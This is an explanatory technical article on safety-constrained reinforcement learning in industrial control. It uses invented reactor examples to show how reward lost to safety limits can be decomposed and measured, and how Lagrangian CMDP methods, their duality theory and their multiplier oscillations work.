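# Safety-constrained reinforcement learning in industrial control: what safety costs in reward

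## Learning controllers and the limits they must respect

Safety-constrained reinforcement learning is the study of controllers that learn from experience to collect as much reward as they can while keeping within stated limits. *Reinforcement learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2020) describes reinforcement learning as a computational approach in which an agent tries to maximise the total reward it receives from a complex and uncertain environment. In industry the environment is a plant, such as a chemical reactor, a data centre's cooling system or a power network. The reward is usually profit or saved energy, and the limits apply to temperatures, pressures and flows. Many plants yield the most reward when they run close to a limit, so engineers want to know how much reward they must give up to operate safely.

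### A reactor as a learning problem

In a hypothetical plant, two liquids react in a stirred tank and give off heat. A valve controls the flow of cold water through a jacket around the tank. The reaction runs faster at higher temperatures, so more product leaves the tank each hour. The plant earns €100 an hour at 90 °C and €10 more for each further degree up to 105 °C, above which by-products reduce the gain. The temperature must stay below 100 °C.

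Once a minute the controller reads the temperature of the tank and the concentration of the product, which together make up the *state*. It then sets the valve, which is the *action*, and the profit of the following minute is the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule that leads from the state to the action. It can be a fixed rule, or it can assign a probability to each valve position, which is how Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it. The *return* is the total reward over a run, often with later rewards discounted:

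G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 with one-minute steps, a euro earned 100 minutes from now counts for about 37 cents. γ is commonly set to 1 for a batch with a fixed end, while a value below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite for a plant that runs indefinitely.

The same action does not always have the same result, because the feed may arrive warmer than usual or the cooling water may run slow. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy reactor much like this one, in which a high coolant flow takes the tank from medium to low temperature nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The mathematical form of such a problem is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving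 from one state to the next, the rewards and the discount factor. The "Markov" assumption is that the present state and action fix the odds of the next state, so the earlier history adds nothing. Differential equations without time delays satisfy it. The assumption is often harder to meet in real plants. Seborg notes in *Automation and Control of Chemical and Petrochemical Plants* that many quality variables have no online sensor and that a laboratory samples them one to three times a day. If the concentration in our tank is one of these, the controller has to work from a history of measurements instead of a full reading of the state.

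Someone who knew all the probabilities could in principle compute the best policy directly. Reinforcement learning does without that knowledge. Many of its algorithms estimate a quantity Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. The algorithm starts from a guess, tries a valve position, records the profit and the new temperature, and moves its guess for the left-hand side a little towards the right-hand side. It repeats this many thousands of times. Studies of process control have mostly settled on *actor–critic* methods, in which one neural network (the actor) outputs the valve position and another (the critic) estimates the return, so that the training procedure can adjust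 the actor in the direction of higher estimated return.

The return for our tank contains no term for the 100 °C limit, so a learner that maximises it will push the temperature past the limit towards 105 °C, where the plant earns €250 an hour, compared with €200 at the limit. The learner also finds out what a valve position does by trying it, including positions that an operator would never try.

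### What already runs the plant

A learned controller almost never arrives at an empty control room. The usual incumbent is the PID loop (proportional, integral, derivative), a technique from the 1930s. It compares a measurement with its desired value, the *setpoint*, and acts on the error e:

u(t) = ū + K [ e(t) + (1/τ_I) ∫ e dt + τ_D de/dt ].

Here u is the valve position and ū its resting value. The proportional term reacts to the present error. The integral term builds up as long as an error persists, and the derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes K, τ_I and τ_D, choosing the sign of K so that excess heat opens the cooling valve. Seborg wrote in the early 2000s that 85 to 95% of feedback loops in the process industries use PID or its version without the derivative term.

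The formula includes a setpoint but no limit. If the tank must stay below 100 °C, someone has to choose a setpoint low enough that ordinary disturbances do not push the temperature past that limit. Plants can also build limits into simple loops. One standard element that Skogestad (2023) describes is the selector, which passes on one of several competing signals. In the reactor, a second loop with a setpoint of 99 °C could run beside the first, and a selector could send the valve whichever signal calls for more cooling. Skogestad also disputes the common view that such arrangements are outdated and that model-based optimisation can solve every control problem. When a study uses "PID" as its baseline, the meaning of the comparison depends on whether that baseline is a bare loop or a well-designed set of loops.

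*Model predictive control* (MPC) includes the limits in the calculation that chooses the valve position. Every minute, the controller uses a mathematical model of the tank to compute the most profitable sequence of valve positions over a finite horizon, say the next thirty minutes, that keeps the predicted temperature below 100 °C at each step and the valve within its range. It applies only the first position. A minute later it takes a new measurement and solves the problem again, so that prediction errors do not accumulate unchecked. If the model is wrong or a disturbance is large, the tank can still cross 100 °C even though every predicted temperature was below it. Robust versions of MPC therefore tighten the limits inside the calculation.

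IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) calls MPC the most successful advanced technology in process control and a standard in various industries since the 1980s, with more than 1,000 installations from one major vendor alone. IFAC (2019), the International Federation of Automatic Control, asked the members of its industry committee which technologies had had a high impact, and 91% named PID and 62% named MPC. The committee had only about 80 members, all with a stake in control engineering, so the percentages show how insiders rank the methods, not how many installations exist.

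The two methods normally work on different levels of the same plant. PID loops move the valves, as often as several times a second. Above them, MPC or some other optimiser runs less often and sends them setpoints. According to the IEEE society, most of the economic benefit comes from this upper level, because holding a poor setpoint perfectly still earns little. A learned policy can be used at either level. Bloor and colleagues think that for well-understood processes it belongs on the upper one, where it chooses setpoints and proven loops below keep the process stable. For poorly understood processes, they see a stronger case for learning the control policy directly from data.

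Reinforcement learning does its heavy computation during training, so a trained network produces its action almost at once, whereas MPC must solve an optimisation problem at every step. However, standard reinforcement learning does not include explicit constraints. In MPC, an engineer can write "temperature below 100 °C" into the problem, and the solver enforces it at every predicted step.

### The layers behind the controller

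A reactor controlled by PID or MPC normally has separate protection systems to prevent an accident if control fails. HSE, the British safety regulator, distinguishes normal operating limits, within which process control keeps the plant, from safe operating limits, which protection systems guard. A *trip* detects that a measurement has passed a set point related to the safe operating limits and brings the equipment to a safe state, for instance by stopping the feed. An *interlock* prevents an operator or controller from taking an action that might start a hazard, such as opening the feed while the cooling pump is off. If our reactor has a trip at 110 °C, then 100 °C is a normal operating limit. Crossing it may spoil some product or shorten the life of a seal, but the temperature would have to rise another ten degrees and the trip would have to fail before the tank was in real danger.

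Engineers call the equipment that carries out such functions a *safety instrumented system*, and HSE cites the standard BS EN 61511 as good practice for managing it. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) gives five reasons why plants normally keep this system apart from process control. A shared fault is less likely to disable both, engineers can change the controller without disturbing the safety system, validation is easier, security is better, and designers have less to analyse. The freedom to change the controller matters particularly for a learned policy, which its owners may retrain every few weeks. However, in a growing number of designs the two systems share a network and sometimes an engineering workstation, and a few designs run both in the same logic unit. Separation is less obvious in such plants, so anyone installing a learned controller has to check for it.

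A learned controller should not rely on the trip to keep the process safe. HSE expects designers to consider how often failures of the ordinary controller will call on the protection system, because more calls mean more chances for it to fail. If a trip fails once in every hundred calls, one call a year gives about one unprotected excursion a century, while one call a month gives one roughly every eight years. HSE puts the boundary between low-demand and high-demand operation at one call a year, so a policy that routinely relies on the trip moves it into the high-demand category. HSE also limits the failure rate that can be claimed for a control system without safety status to no better than one failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. If a learned controller must do better than that for a risk to be shown to be tolerable, it is a safety system and must meet the standards for one.

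### How strict, and from when

In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) distinguish three strengths of a requirement such as "the temperature must stay below 100 °C", and in the reactor the three give very different results.

Under the weakest kind of safety requirement, the controller respects the limit on average. For example, a tank might be allowed to spend an average of one minute a day above 100 °C, measured over many days. A policy that stays below the limit for twenty-nine days and then spends half an hour above it on the thirtieth meets this requirement exactly. Budgets of this kind define the constrained Markov decision process, the standard framework for safe reinforcement learning. Brunke and colleagues group them with the looser practice of penalising violations in the reward without a fixed budget.

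A *chance constraint* requires the limit to hold with at least a stated probability, which can apply to each time step or to the whole run. If a tank must be below 100 °C in any given minute with probability 99.9%, an average of 1.44 bad minutes is still allowed in a day of 1,440. If the minutes were independent, only about 24% of days would pass without a violation. In a real tank bad minutes come in clusters, so clean days would be more common and bad days worse. A *joint* chance constraint applies to the whole run and is much harder to solve for. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a common workaround, which is to limit the expected number of violating steps, because the probability of any violation during a run can never exceed that number. Keeping the expected number of bad minutes to 0.01 a day, or about seven in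 a million, therefore ensures at least a 99% chance of a clean day. This is safe but can be stricter than necessary, because a cluster of ten bad minutes counts ten times in the expectation but affects only one day.

The strongest requirement is a *hard constraint*, which the controller must satisfy at every step of every run. Formally, it is a chance constraint with a required probability of 1, but no number of runs without a violation can prove that one is impossible. The proof has to come from assumptions about the plant, for example that the feed never arrives more than five degrees too warm and that the cooling pump never fails. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that hard constraints are difficult to learn and that designers often enforce them from outside the learner, with safety filters and similar devices that check each action before it reaches the plant.

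There are other formulations besides these three. Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven, including one that requires the *total* violation in a run to stay within its budget with probability 1. With a run of one day and a budget of one minute, that would rule out the half hour on the thirtieth day but still allow up to one minute of violation each day.

It also matters when the requirement begins to apply. *Training* is the phase in which the policy is still trying out actions, and *deployment* is the phase in which the finished policy runs the plant. If all the training takes place in a simulator, safety during training matters little in practice, because a simulated tank at 130 °C harms nobody. It becomes urgent once the policy learns on the plant, or continues to adjust there because the simulator was not accurate enough. Kushwaha and colleagues include both phases in their definition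 of safe reinforcement learning. An algorithm can easily satisfy the requirement in one phase and fail it in the other. For example, a method that meets its budget after a million steps may have exceeded it for most of the steps before.

Bloor and colleagues judge that process plants typically need hard safety in training as well as in deployment. By that standard, the usual constrained methods fall short because they mainly offer what the paper calls statistical safety, meaning that the limit holds in expectation, and they offer it only for the policy that emerges at the end of training.

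The verdict is Bloor and colleagues' expert judgement, which they do not support with a count of plants or limits. Their general statement of the control problem is milder, requiring the state to stay within its limits with probability at least 1 − δ at each step and treating full enforcement as the special case δ = 0. Much of the process-control work they review also aims to satisfy chance constraints. How far the strict reading holds depends on the limit. A valve cannot open beyond 100%, and no plant manager would accept an average number of trips at 110 °C as part of training. The 100 °C limit is more debatable. If crossing it for a minute means some off-grade product, an owner could reasonably tolerate a few such minutes a year in exchange for running two degrees hotter, which in the example brings in €20 an hour. The owner could not reasonably accept this if the limit protects a seal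 that fails the first time it overheats.

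## What the cost of safety can mean

In the reactor described above, each degree below the 100 °C limit costs €10 an hour, so an owner whose tank runs at 97 °C loses €30 an hour. The limit itself and poor valve positions can each add to that loss. Any of these losses could be called "the cost of safety", but they have different remedies. A more exact safety mechanism could recover part of the €30. Only a higher limit, which might need a tougher seal, would recover the loss due to the limit itself. The remedy for poor valve positions is more or better training of the controller.

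### Four differences

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π, measured in profit or saved energy, with no deduction for violations. J_free is the highest J of any policy. J_limit is the highest among policies that respect the limit, and J_mech is the highest among policies that the plant's safety mechanism allows. J_trained is the return of the policy that training produces, and J_inc is the return of the incumbent controller. The differences between consecutive values, in this order, give three losses and a gain. This division and its names are specific to this reference and are not standard terms.

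In a second invented reactor, less sensitive to temperature than the first, the best possible policy with no temperature limit would earn 100 units of profit an hour. The best policy within the limit earns 94. The plant has a safety filter that keeps the tank 3 °C away from the limit, and the best policy behind that filter earns 91. Training produces a policy that earns 85, and the old PID loops earned 80.

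| Quantity | Formula | Invented reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the constraint | J_free − J_limit | 100 − 94 = 6 |
| Loss to caution | J_limit − J_mech | 94 − 91 = 3 |
| Learning shortfall | J_mech − J_trained | 91 − 85 = 6 |
| Gain over the incumbent | J_trained − J_inc | 85 − 80 = 5 |

The trained policy earns 15 units less than the unlimited optimum. Its developers could still truthfully report a 6% gain in profit with no violations, and a reader might conclude that safety had not reduced profit. The 6% depends on how well the old loops worked. If an engineer had retuned them to earn 86 units, the same policy would show a loss of about 1%, but the three losses in the table would be the same.

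The reward lost to the constraint itself cannot be negative, because removing a limit only adds policies to choose from. The reward lost to the safety mechanism's caution cannot be negative either, provided the mechanism allows only policies that respect the limit. The same is true of the reward lost to imperfect learning, as long as the trained policy runs behind the mechanism. A negative value in a published comparison therefore means that some number is mislabeled. For example, the filter may allow violations of the limit, or a badly trained policy may have been used in place of the best one.

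That substitution is common because nobody knows J_free for a complicated plant. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of simulated tasks in which an agent acts on what it sees, uses the reward of a learner that ignores violations as the upper bound in each task. This is an upper bound for the algorithms in the comparison, but a better learner might exceed it. The estimate can be badly wrong if the unconstrained learner fails to learn the task. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained a simulated racing car with a standard algorithm and no safety constraint. It scored 1.3 on the track with the most obstacles and only 1.6 on an empty one, because the reward was too sparse to learn from. A constrained learner scored 0.3 on the harder track. Subtracting the two scores on that track gives a cost of safety of 1.0, but neither learner had learned the task.

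Some training procedures already produce most of the numbers needed to estimate how much reward safety takes away. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) starts by training a policy for the unconstrained problem, then trains constrained policies at several back-offs (distances kept from the limit). Publishing the return at each stage would give estimates of the reward lost to the constraint itself and the further reward lost to caution. Both would be rough, because training may not find the best policy at each stage.

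### The frontier

So far the limit has been all or nothing. If the owner tolerates some violation, J_limit becomes a curve. With C(π) for the expected total of the violation signal and d for the budget, it is

F(d) = max J(π) over all policies with C(π) ≤ d.

This curve is the *frontier* of return against violations. For the second reactor, with violations counted in minutes above the limit, it might look like this.

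| Minutes above the limit allowed per day | 0 | 60 | 200 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best profit per hour | 94 | 97 | 99 | 100 |

Allowing the first hour of violation adds 3 units of return, because the best policy uses that hour at the time of day when running hot increases return most. The curve is flat beyond 600 minutes because even a policy with no limit on violation would use no more than that. The slope at any point is the extra return per extra unit of violation budget, which Lagrangian methods estimate as their multiplier.

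Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that such a frontier is concave, meaning it never gets steeper as the budget grows. Suppose one policy earns 94 units with no violations and another earns 99 units with 200 minutes of violations a day. An operator who tosses a coin each morning to choose between them averages 96.5 units and 100 minutes, so the best policy for a 100-minute budget must earn at least 96.5 units. The proof uses the discounted share of time a policy spends in each state-action pair. Return and violations are both linear in these shares, and any mixture of two achievable sets of shares is also achievable.

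The proof of concavity relies on policies that may act at random. Kushwaha and colleagues note that an optimal policy sometimes has to choose at random between a few fixed policies to meet its budget exactly. Few plant managers would accept that, and without randomisation the curve is not always concave. In most plants, though, concavity means that removing the last violations sacrifices the most reward.

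In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) trained two learning algorithms and set up an MPC controller to heat a simulated house with a heat pump. Each minimised energy use plus a weighted penalty for leaving the comfort band, with twelve weights between 0.02 and 2. As the weight grew, the energy needed to avoid one more kelvin-hour of discomfort (one degree outside the band for one hour) rose by a factor of about 100. Theory predicts about the same increase, because a controller that minimises energy plus w times the violation reduces discomfort until avoiding one more kelvin-hour would take w units of energy.

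The frontier does not always reach zero violations. The house has no cooling, and a test period can begin with the rooms already outside the band, so no controller can avoid every violation. J_limit is then undefined for a strict limit, and one has to measure the reward lost to safety from the lowest achievable violation.

In the second reactor, the trained policy earns 85 units with no violation. Suppose a rival policy earns 92 units with 60 minutes of violation a day. The best possible policy would earn 94 units with no violation and 97 with 60 minutes, so the larger budget accounts for 3 of the rival's 7 extra units. The other 4 reflect better use of the budget, since the rival falls 5 units short of the frontier and the first policy falls 9 short. A reader cannot work out this split from the two results alone. A single result is even less informative, because it doesn't show whether allowing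 another ten minutes of violation would add a lot of reward or none.

Researchers still often evaluate policies at only one budget. Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, uses a limit of 25 on the violation signal. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to check whether a policy stays below 25 on average and then compare returns.

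Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, traced frontiers for eight of the tasks by training with 25 different fixed weights on violations, ten runs each. In one navigation task the curve was steep up to a signal of about 20 and nearly flat after that, while in another it was close to a straight line. They also trained a standard constrained learner at limits of 10 and 25. When driving to a goal, its return was 6.6 at the stricter limit and 22.8 at the looser one. When driving in a circle, its return was about 42 at both. Tightening the limit therefore reduced return by about 70% in the first task and had no measurable effect in the second, which a test at 25 alone would not have shown. In several tasks, the best method among those that met the limit also changed with the limit, although the differences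 were often small compared with the spread between runs.

Every point on these measured curves comes from a trained policy and so includes a learning shortfall, which means the curves are not quite frontiers in the sense of the formula. The curve for a simulated hopping robot is steep at first, flatter between about 25 and 300, and then steep again. A true frontier over randomised policies cannot become steeper again after flattening, so either training fell short in the middle of the range or the smoothing across noisy runs distorted the curve.

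### Limits that cost nothing

The price of the constraint is zero whenever some policy that is optimal without the limit also respects it. In the first reactor, profit peaks at 105 °C. If the limit were 108 °C and disturbances never exceeded 3 °C, the most profitable policy would respect the limit anyway. The limit would not *bind*, and a study that reported safety "at no cost" on such a plant would have tested very little. The safety mechanism could still be expensive. A filter that kept the tank 5 °C below the limit would hold it at 103 °C and lose €20 an hour, all because its margin was wider than the disturbances required.

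Many limits restrict the controller only some of the time. Liebeskind and colleagues left the summer out of their results because their heating-only house needs almost no heat for those three months. Had they averaged over the whole year, the reward lost to the lower comfort limit would have looked smaller than it is in winter.

A limit can also cost nothing because breaking it lowers total reward. Suppose that running the second reactor above its limit earns 100 units an hour but trips the plant once in every 100 hours of running, and that a restart takes ten hours. The plant then earns 10,000 units in 110 hours, or about 91 an hour, which is less than the 94 available within the limit. If smaller breaches are no more profitable than staying within the limit, a profit-maximising owner would keep to it without being told to, and its price is zero. If a restart took only three hours, running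 above the limit would earn about 97 an hour, and the limit would have a price of about 3.

This works only if the reward includes the lost production and the repairs. Many simulators keep running after a violation, and there the same limit would appear to reduce the reward by 6 units. Discounting can also hide the loss. At γ = 0.99 per minute, a ten-hour shutdown counts as only about 100 minutes of lost profit, but running hot becomes unprofitable only when the restart takes more than about 380 minutes. So the learner would run hot and lose money over the year.

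### When safety and reward rise together

A controller on the frontier between return and constraint violation can increase its return only by violating constraints more. Most real controllers are below the frontier and can improve on both at once. *Development of a Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2021) compared learned cooling policies for a large office building with a preset reference schedule. Two of the learned policies cut both energy cost and discomfort. That is a real gain over the schedule, but it mainly shows how far the schedule was from the frontier.

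*Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control* (Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues, 2022) adds the missing reference point, the best possible heating sequence for each test period. Its learned policies for a bedroom in a Swiss research building beat two rule-based thermostats on both energy and comfort, as in the office. They used about as much energy as the optimum but had a little over 20% more discomfort, so comfort could still improve without using more energy. The optimum was computed using the weather and sensor noise for the whole period, which no controller has in advance, so the gap overstates how far the learned policies fell short of what was achievable.

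Safety devices can also help a learner during training. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had a simulated car drive as fast as it could along a circle inside a square wall. A car trained behind a safety filter ended with a higher return than one trained without it. The constraint itself cannot explain this, because the unfiltered car was free to drive every path that the filtered car drove. The unfiltered car must have fallen further short of the best return it could have achieved, and Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter avoided wasting training trials on unsafe driving. The limit also still affected the unfiltered car, because touching the wall ended its run and lost it all the reward it could still have collected, much like a plant that trips.

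Oh and colleagues also prove that a filter that intervenes only when necessary does not lower the best achievable return. They compare it with the best *safe* policy, so the theorem shows that the filter loses no return through excess caution. The safety constraint itself can still lower return relative to the best unconstrained policy.

### Penalties inside the reward

Many applied studies have no separate limit. They subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation. For a simulated data centre, *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) uses, in slightly simplified notation,

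r = −0.5 · E/E_max − 0.0025 · (ΔT_west + ΔT_east)/T_max,

where E is the electrical power of the cooling system, each ΔT is the distance of a server zone from the band of 20 to 26 °C, and E_max and T_max are scaling constants. A total of this reward does not reveal whether a controller saved power or kept the servers within the band.

Including a penalty for violations in the reward also distorts the measured cost of the constraint. Suppose the second reactor's reward loses 0.03 units for every daily minute above the limit. According to the frontier table, the best policy would then spend 60 minutes a day above the limit and score 97 − 1.8 = 95.2. The best policy within the limit still scores 94, so the limit appears to cost 1.2 units. At 0.06 units a minute, no violation in the table is worth its penalty, and the limit appears to cost nothing. Yet the plant still earns 94 units within the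 limit and would earn 100 without it, a difference of 6. Measuring the cost correctly requires removing the penalty before comparing rewards, which is why J contains no deduction for violations. *HASARD* likewise plots its penalised learner's reward before the deduction.

The penalty is still a valid way to choose a point on the frontier. Paternain and colleagues show that varying the weights traces the same frontier as varying the budgets, although there is no simple rule for finding the weight that matches a given budget. The choice of point can matter more than the choice of algorithm. At the largest of the twelve weights, the three controllers that Liebeskind and colleagues tested differed by at most 2% in energy use, while replacing the penalty with a strict limit changed energy use by 7 to 33%. A comparison between two algorithms with different penalty weights may therefore mostly reflect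 the difference in weights.

The meaning of a weight also changes from one plant to the next. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark that covers thousands of simulated buildings, points out that the scale of energy use depends on the equipment and the type of building, so engineers often tune the weights by hand for each building. It rescales both terms by the performance of a baseline policy in each type of building. Without a correction like this, a weight that deters violations in a small house may be too weak to deter them in an office tower.

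## Limits on average violations: constrained Markov decision processes

In a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), the owner sets how much violation is tolerable, and the algorithm searches for the penalty weight that leads to that amount. If the owner subtracted a penalty from the reward themselves, they would have to choose the weight before knowing how many violations it would lead to.

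### The budget and its multiplier

In a CMDP, each step produces a violation signal c(s, a) alongside the reward. The task is to find the policy at one point of the frontier, the one that belongs to the owner's budget d:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

In the reactor, c could be 1 for every minute above 100 °C and 0 otherwise, or it could be the number of degrees above the limit. A plant with several limits has a signal and a budget for each. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a violation 500 steps into a run counts less than 1% as much as one at the start, so a policy can stay within a discounted budget and still break the limit often in the second half of a long run.

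If the plant has few states and someone knows all its probabilities, a standard solver can compute the best policy. Kushwaha and colleagues set this out as a linear programme. Its unknowns are the discounted shares of time that the plant spends in each state–action pair, and one balance equation per state keeps those shares consistent with the plant's dynamics. Most real plants are too large for this or lack the model, so learning algorithms usually work with the *Lagrangian*:

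L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ is the multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L collects the most penalised reward, r − λc. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can search for that policy. The remaining task is to find the right λ for each limit.

Suppose a plant has only two policies. The fast one has a return of 100 and 10 expected violations per run, and the slow one has a return of 80 and no violations. The budget allows an average of 2 violations per run. An operator who picks the fast policy at random for a fifth of the runs meets that budget and gets an average return of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 80 = 84. With a budget of 3, the operator could use the fast policy for three runs in ten and average 86. Raising the budget by 1 therefore raises the average return by 2, which is the value of the multiplier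 at the optimum.

If return is in euros, the multiplier is €2 per violation. If a violation costs the owner less than that in repairs and spoiled product, a larger violation budget would increase profit. The €2 figure holds only near the present budget, because the frontier usually flattens as the budget grows.

There is a way to find the 2 without knowing the best mixture. For each λ, compute the highest value of L that any policy can reach:

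D(λ) = max(100 − 10λ, 80) + 2λ.

This gives 100 at λ = 0, 92 at λ = 1, 84 at λ = 2 and 86 at λ = 3. D is never lower than the best return within the budget, because L is at least the return for any policy that respects the budget. The minimum of D is thus an upper bound on that best return. Here the minimum is 84, at λ = 2, which equals the best return, so the *duality gap*, the difference between the two, is zero.

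### When the gap is zero

Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for every discounted CMDP that meets three conditions. The rewards and violation signals must be bounded, the learner must be able to choose any policy, including random ones, and at least one policy must stay strictly below every budget (*Slater's condition*). The proof uses the concave frontier described earlier. The result is not obvious, because return is not a concave function of the policy itself, and for non-concave problems the bound from D can be far too high. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that a constrained problem is fundamentally no harder than an ordinary one, apart from the comparatively simple search for the multipliers.

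These conditions can fail in a plant. If the owner forbids random choices between policies, the best return within the budget of 2 drops to 80 while the minimum of D stays at 84, leaving a gap of 4. Slater's condition fails for a budget of zero because the total of a nonnegative signal cannot be below zero, so the theorem does not cover a limit that the plant must never break.

A neural network cannot represent every policy either. Paternain and colleagues show that an error of ε in the action probabilities shifts the shares of time by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε at γ = 0.99. The best weights for a sufficiently expressive network make the loss as small as one likes, but training may not find them.

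The theorem also assumes a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers policies that must meet their budget across a range of probabilities, as an engineer might require for a plant whose cooling water varies. It constructs an example with a positive duality gap, which vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value. The mixing argument fails for a range because the rule for choosing actions that reproduces a mixture of two policies can depend on the probabilities, so there may be no single rule that works for all of them.

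### The alternating update

In practice the learner cannot compute D, so it alternates between improving the policy and the multiplier. The most common version is PPO-Lagrangian, which builds on *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an actor–critic method that limits how much one update can change the action probabilities.

The current policy first runs for a while, and the learner records rewards and violation signals. One critic estimates how much better than average each action was for return, and a second critic does the same for violations. The learner subtracts λ times the second estimate from the first and shifts the policy towards actions with a high result. Then it compares the average violation in the recorded runs with the budget and updates the multiplier:

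λ ← max(0, λ + η (C − d)),

where η is a step size. Violations above the budget raise λ, and violations below it lower λ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the multiplier a learned price and points out that the method needs only small changes to existing code, which helps to explain its popularity.

As a test, suppose the two-policy plant has η = 0.1, λ starts at 0.3, and the learner always finds the better policy for the current λ. The fast policy is better when λ is below 2.

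| Update | λ before | Policy | Violations | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | fast | 10 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | fast | 10 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.9 | fast | 10 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.7 | slow | 0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | slow | 0 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 2.3 | slow | 0 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 2.1 | slow | 0 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 1.9 | fast | 10 | 2.7 |

From the third update on, the multiplier repeats a five-update cycle with one fast policy and four slow ones. Over a cycle, the return averages 84 and the violations average 2, which matches the correct solution, but neither the fast policy nor the slow one is that solution. If training stops after update 8, the plant gets a controller with ten violations per run, and if it stops one update earlier, the controller has none. The first two updates also add 16 violations beyond the budget, which later updates never offset.

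*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* bases its method on the cycle. Its policy receives the current multiplier as an extra input, and the multiplier keeps changing while the controller runs. In the two-policy plant, such a controller would run fast once in every five runs, without random choice, and meet the budget in the long run.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why solving for the best λ at each turn, instead of taking small steps, fails. While the policy stays fixed, L is linear in λ, so the best λ is zero when violations are below the budget and the largest allowed value when they are above it. The penalty would therefore switch fully on and off.

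### Why the multiplier lags

Unlike the two-policy learner, a neural policy changes gradually and can settle between fast and slow running, but it often still oscillates. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the oscillation to the update rule, which adds up past errors and is therefore equivalent to a PID controller with only an integral term.

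If violations start above the budget, the multiplier λ rises until they return to it. The penalty is therefore highest just when the policy no longer needs correcting, and it pushes violations below the budget. λ then starts to fall, but by the time it is low enough to let the policy collect more reward, violations are well under the budget, and they soon rise above it again. In a plot of one training run by Stooke and colleagues, violations and λ oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

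The mathematics is that of a weight on a spring. Let x be the policy's parameters, f the negative of the return and g the violation in excess of the budget. If both updates run continuously, they combine into

ẍ + A ẋ + α g ∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g,

where α is the multiplier's learning rate. The last term pulls the policy back towards the budget, and A damps the motion. The damping comes from the curvature of return and violations. In the two-policy plant, both are straight lines in the share of fast runs, so A is zero, and a learner that adjusted this share gradually would swing around one fifth without ever settling.

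Stooke and colleagues observe that if the multiplier λ changes much more slowly than the policy, as the usual convergence proofs assume, many policies may still break the budget before the penalty takes full effect. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports this pattern in a simulated plant, where the early policies followed demand closely but broke the temperature limits until the multipliers had grown.

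The remedy that Stooke and colleagues propose is to give the multiplier the other two terms of a PID controller. With e for the current excess over the budget,

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I Σe + K_D Δe).

The sum works as before. The proportional term contributes to A in the equation above in a way that can only increase the damping. The derivative term acts only when violations are rising, and it raises the penalty before they have risen far. In a task where a simulated four-legged robot presses buttons, this method damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations during training.

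The method also divides the penalised objective by 1 + λ, as *CSPO* (2026) describes. At λ = 2, return then has a weight of one third and violations two thirds. Without this division, a large multiplier would also make every policy update larger. *CSPO* identifies the extra settings the owner has to tune as the drawback.

### Fixed weights, trust regions and learned multipliers

The simplest alternative is to keep the penalty weight λ fixed. It then cannot oscillate, but no fixed value gives the right answer in the two-policy plant. At 1.9 the learner always runs fast and has 10 violations, at 2.1 it always runs slow and has none, and at exactly 2 the two policies score equally. Real frontiers are rarely this straight, but wherever one is nearly straight, a small change in the weight changes the policy a lot. Paternain and colleagues judge that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving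 the learning problem.

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the first version of the study by Spoor and colleagues discussed earlier, tested whether a learned multiplier can match the best fixed weight on four simulated navigation tasks with a limit of 25. In two of them, the learned multiplier matched the best fixed weight in both return and violations. In the other two, pressing buttons and pushing a box, it did better. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the path that learning takes. A fixed weight makes the learner cautious from the start, whereas a multiplier that begins near zero lets it learn the task first and then reduce its violations to meet the limit. Since both learners faced the same limit, the improvement is a smaller learning shortfall. Training on the pushing task ended before it had converged, so some of the advantage there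 may only reflect faster learning.

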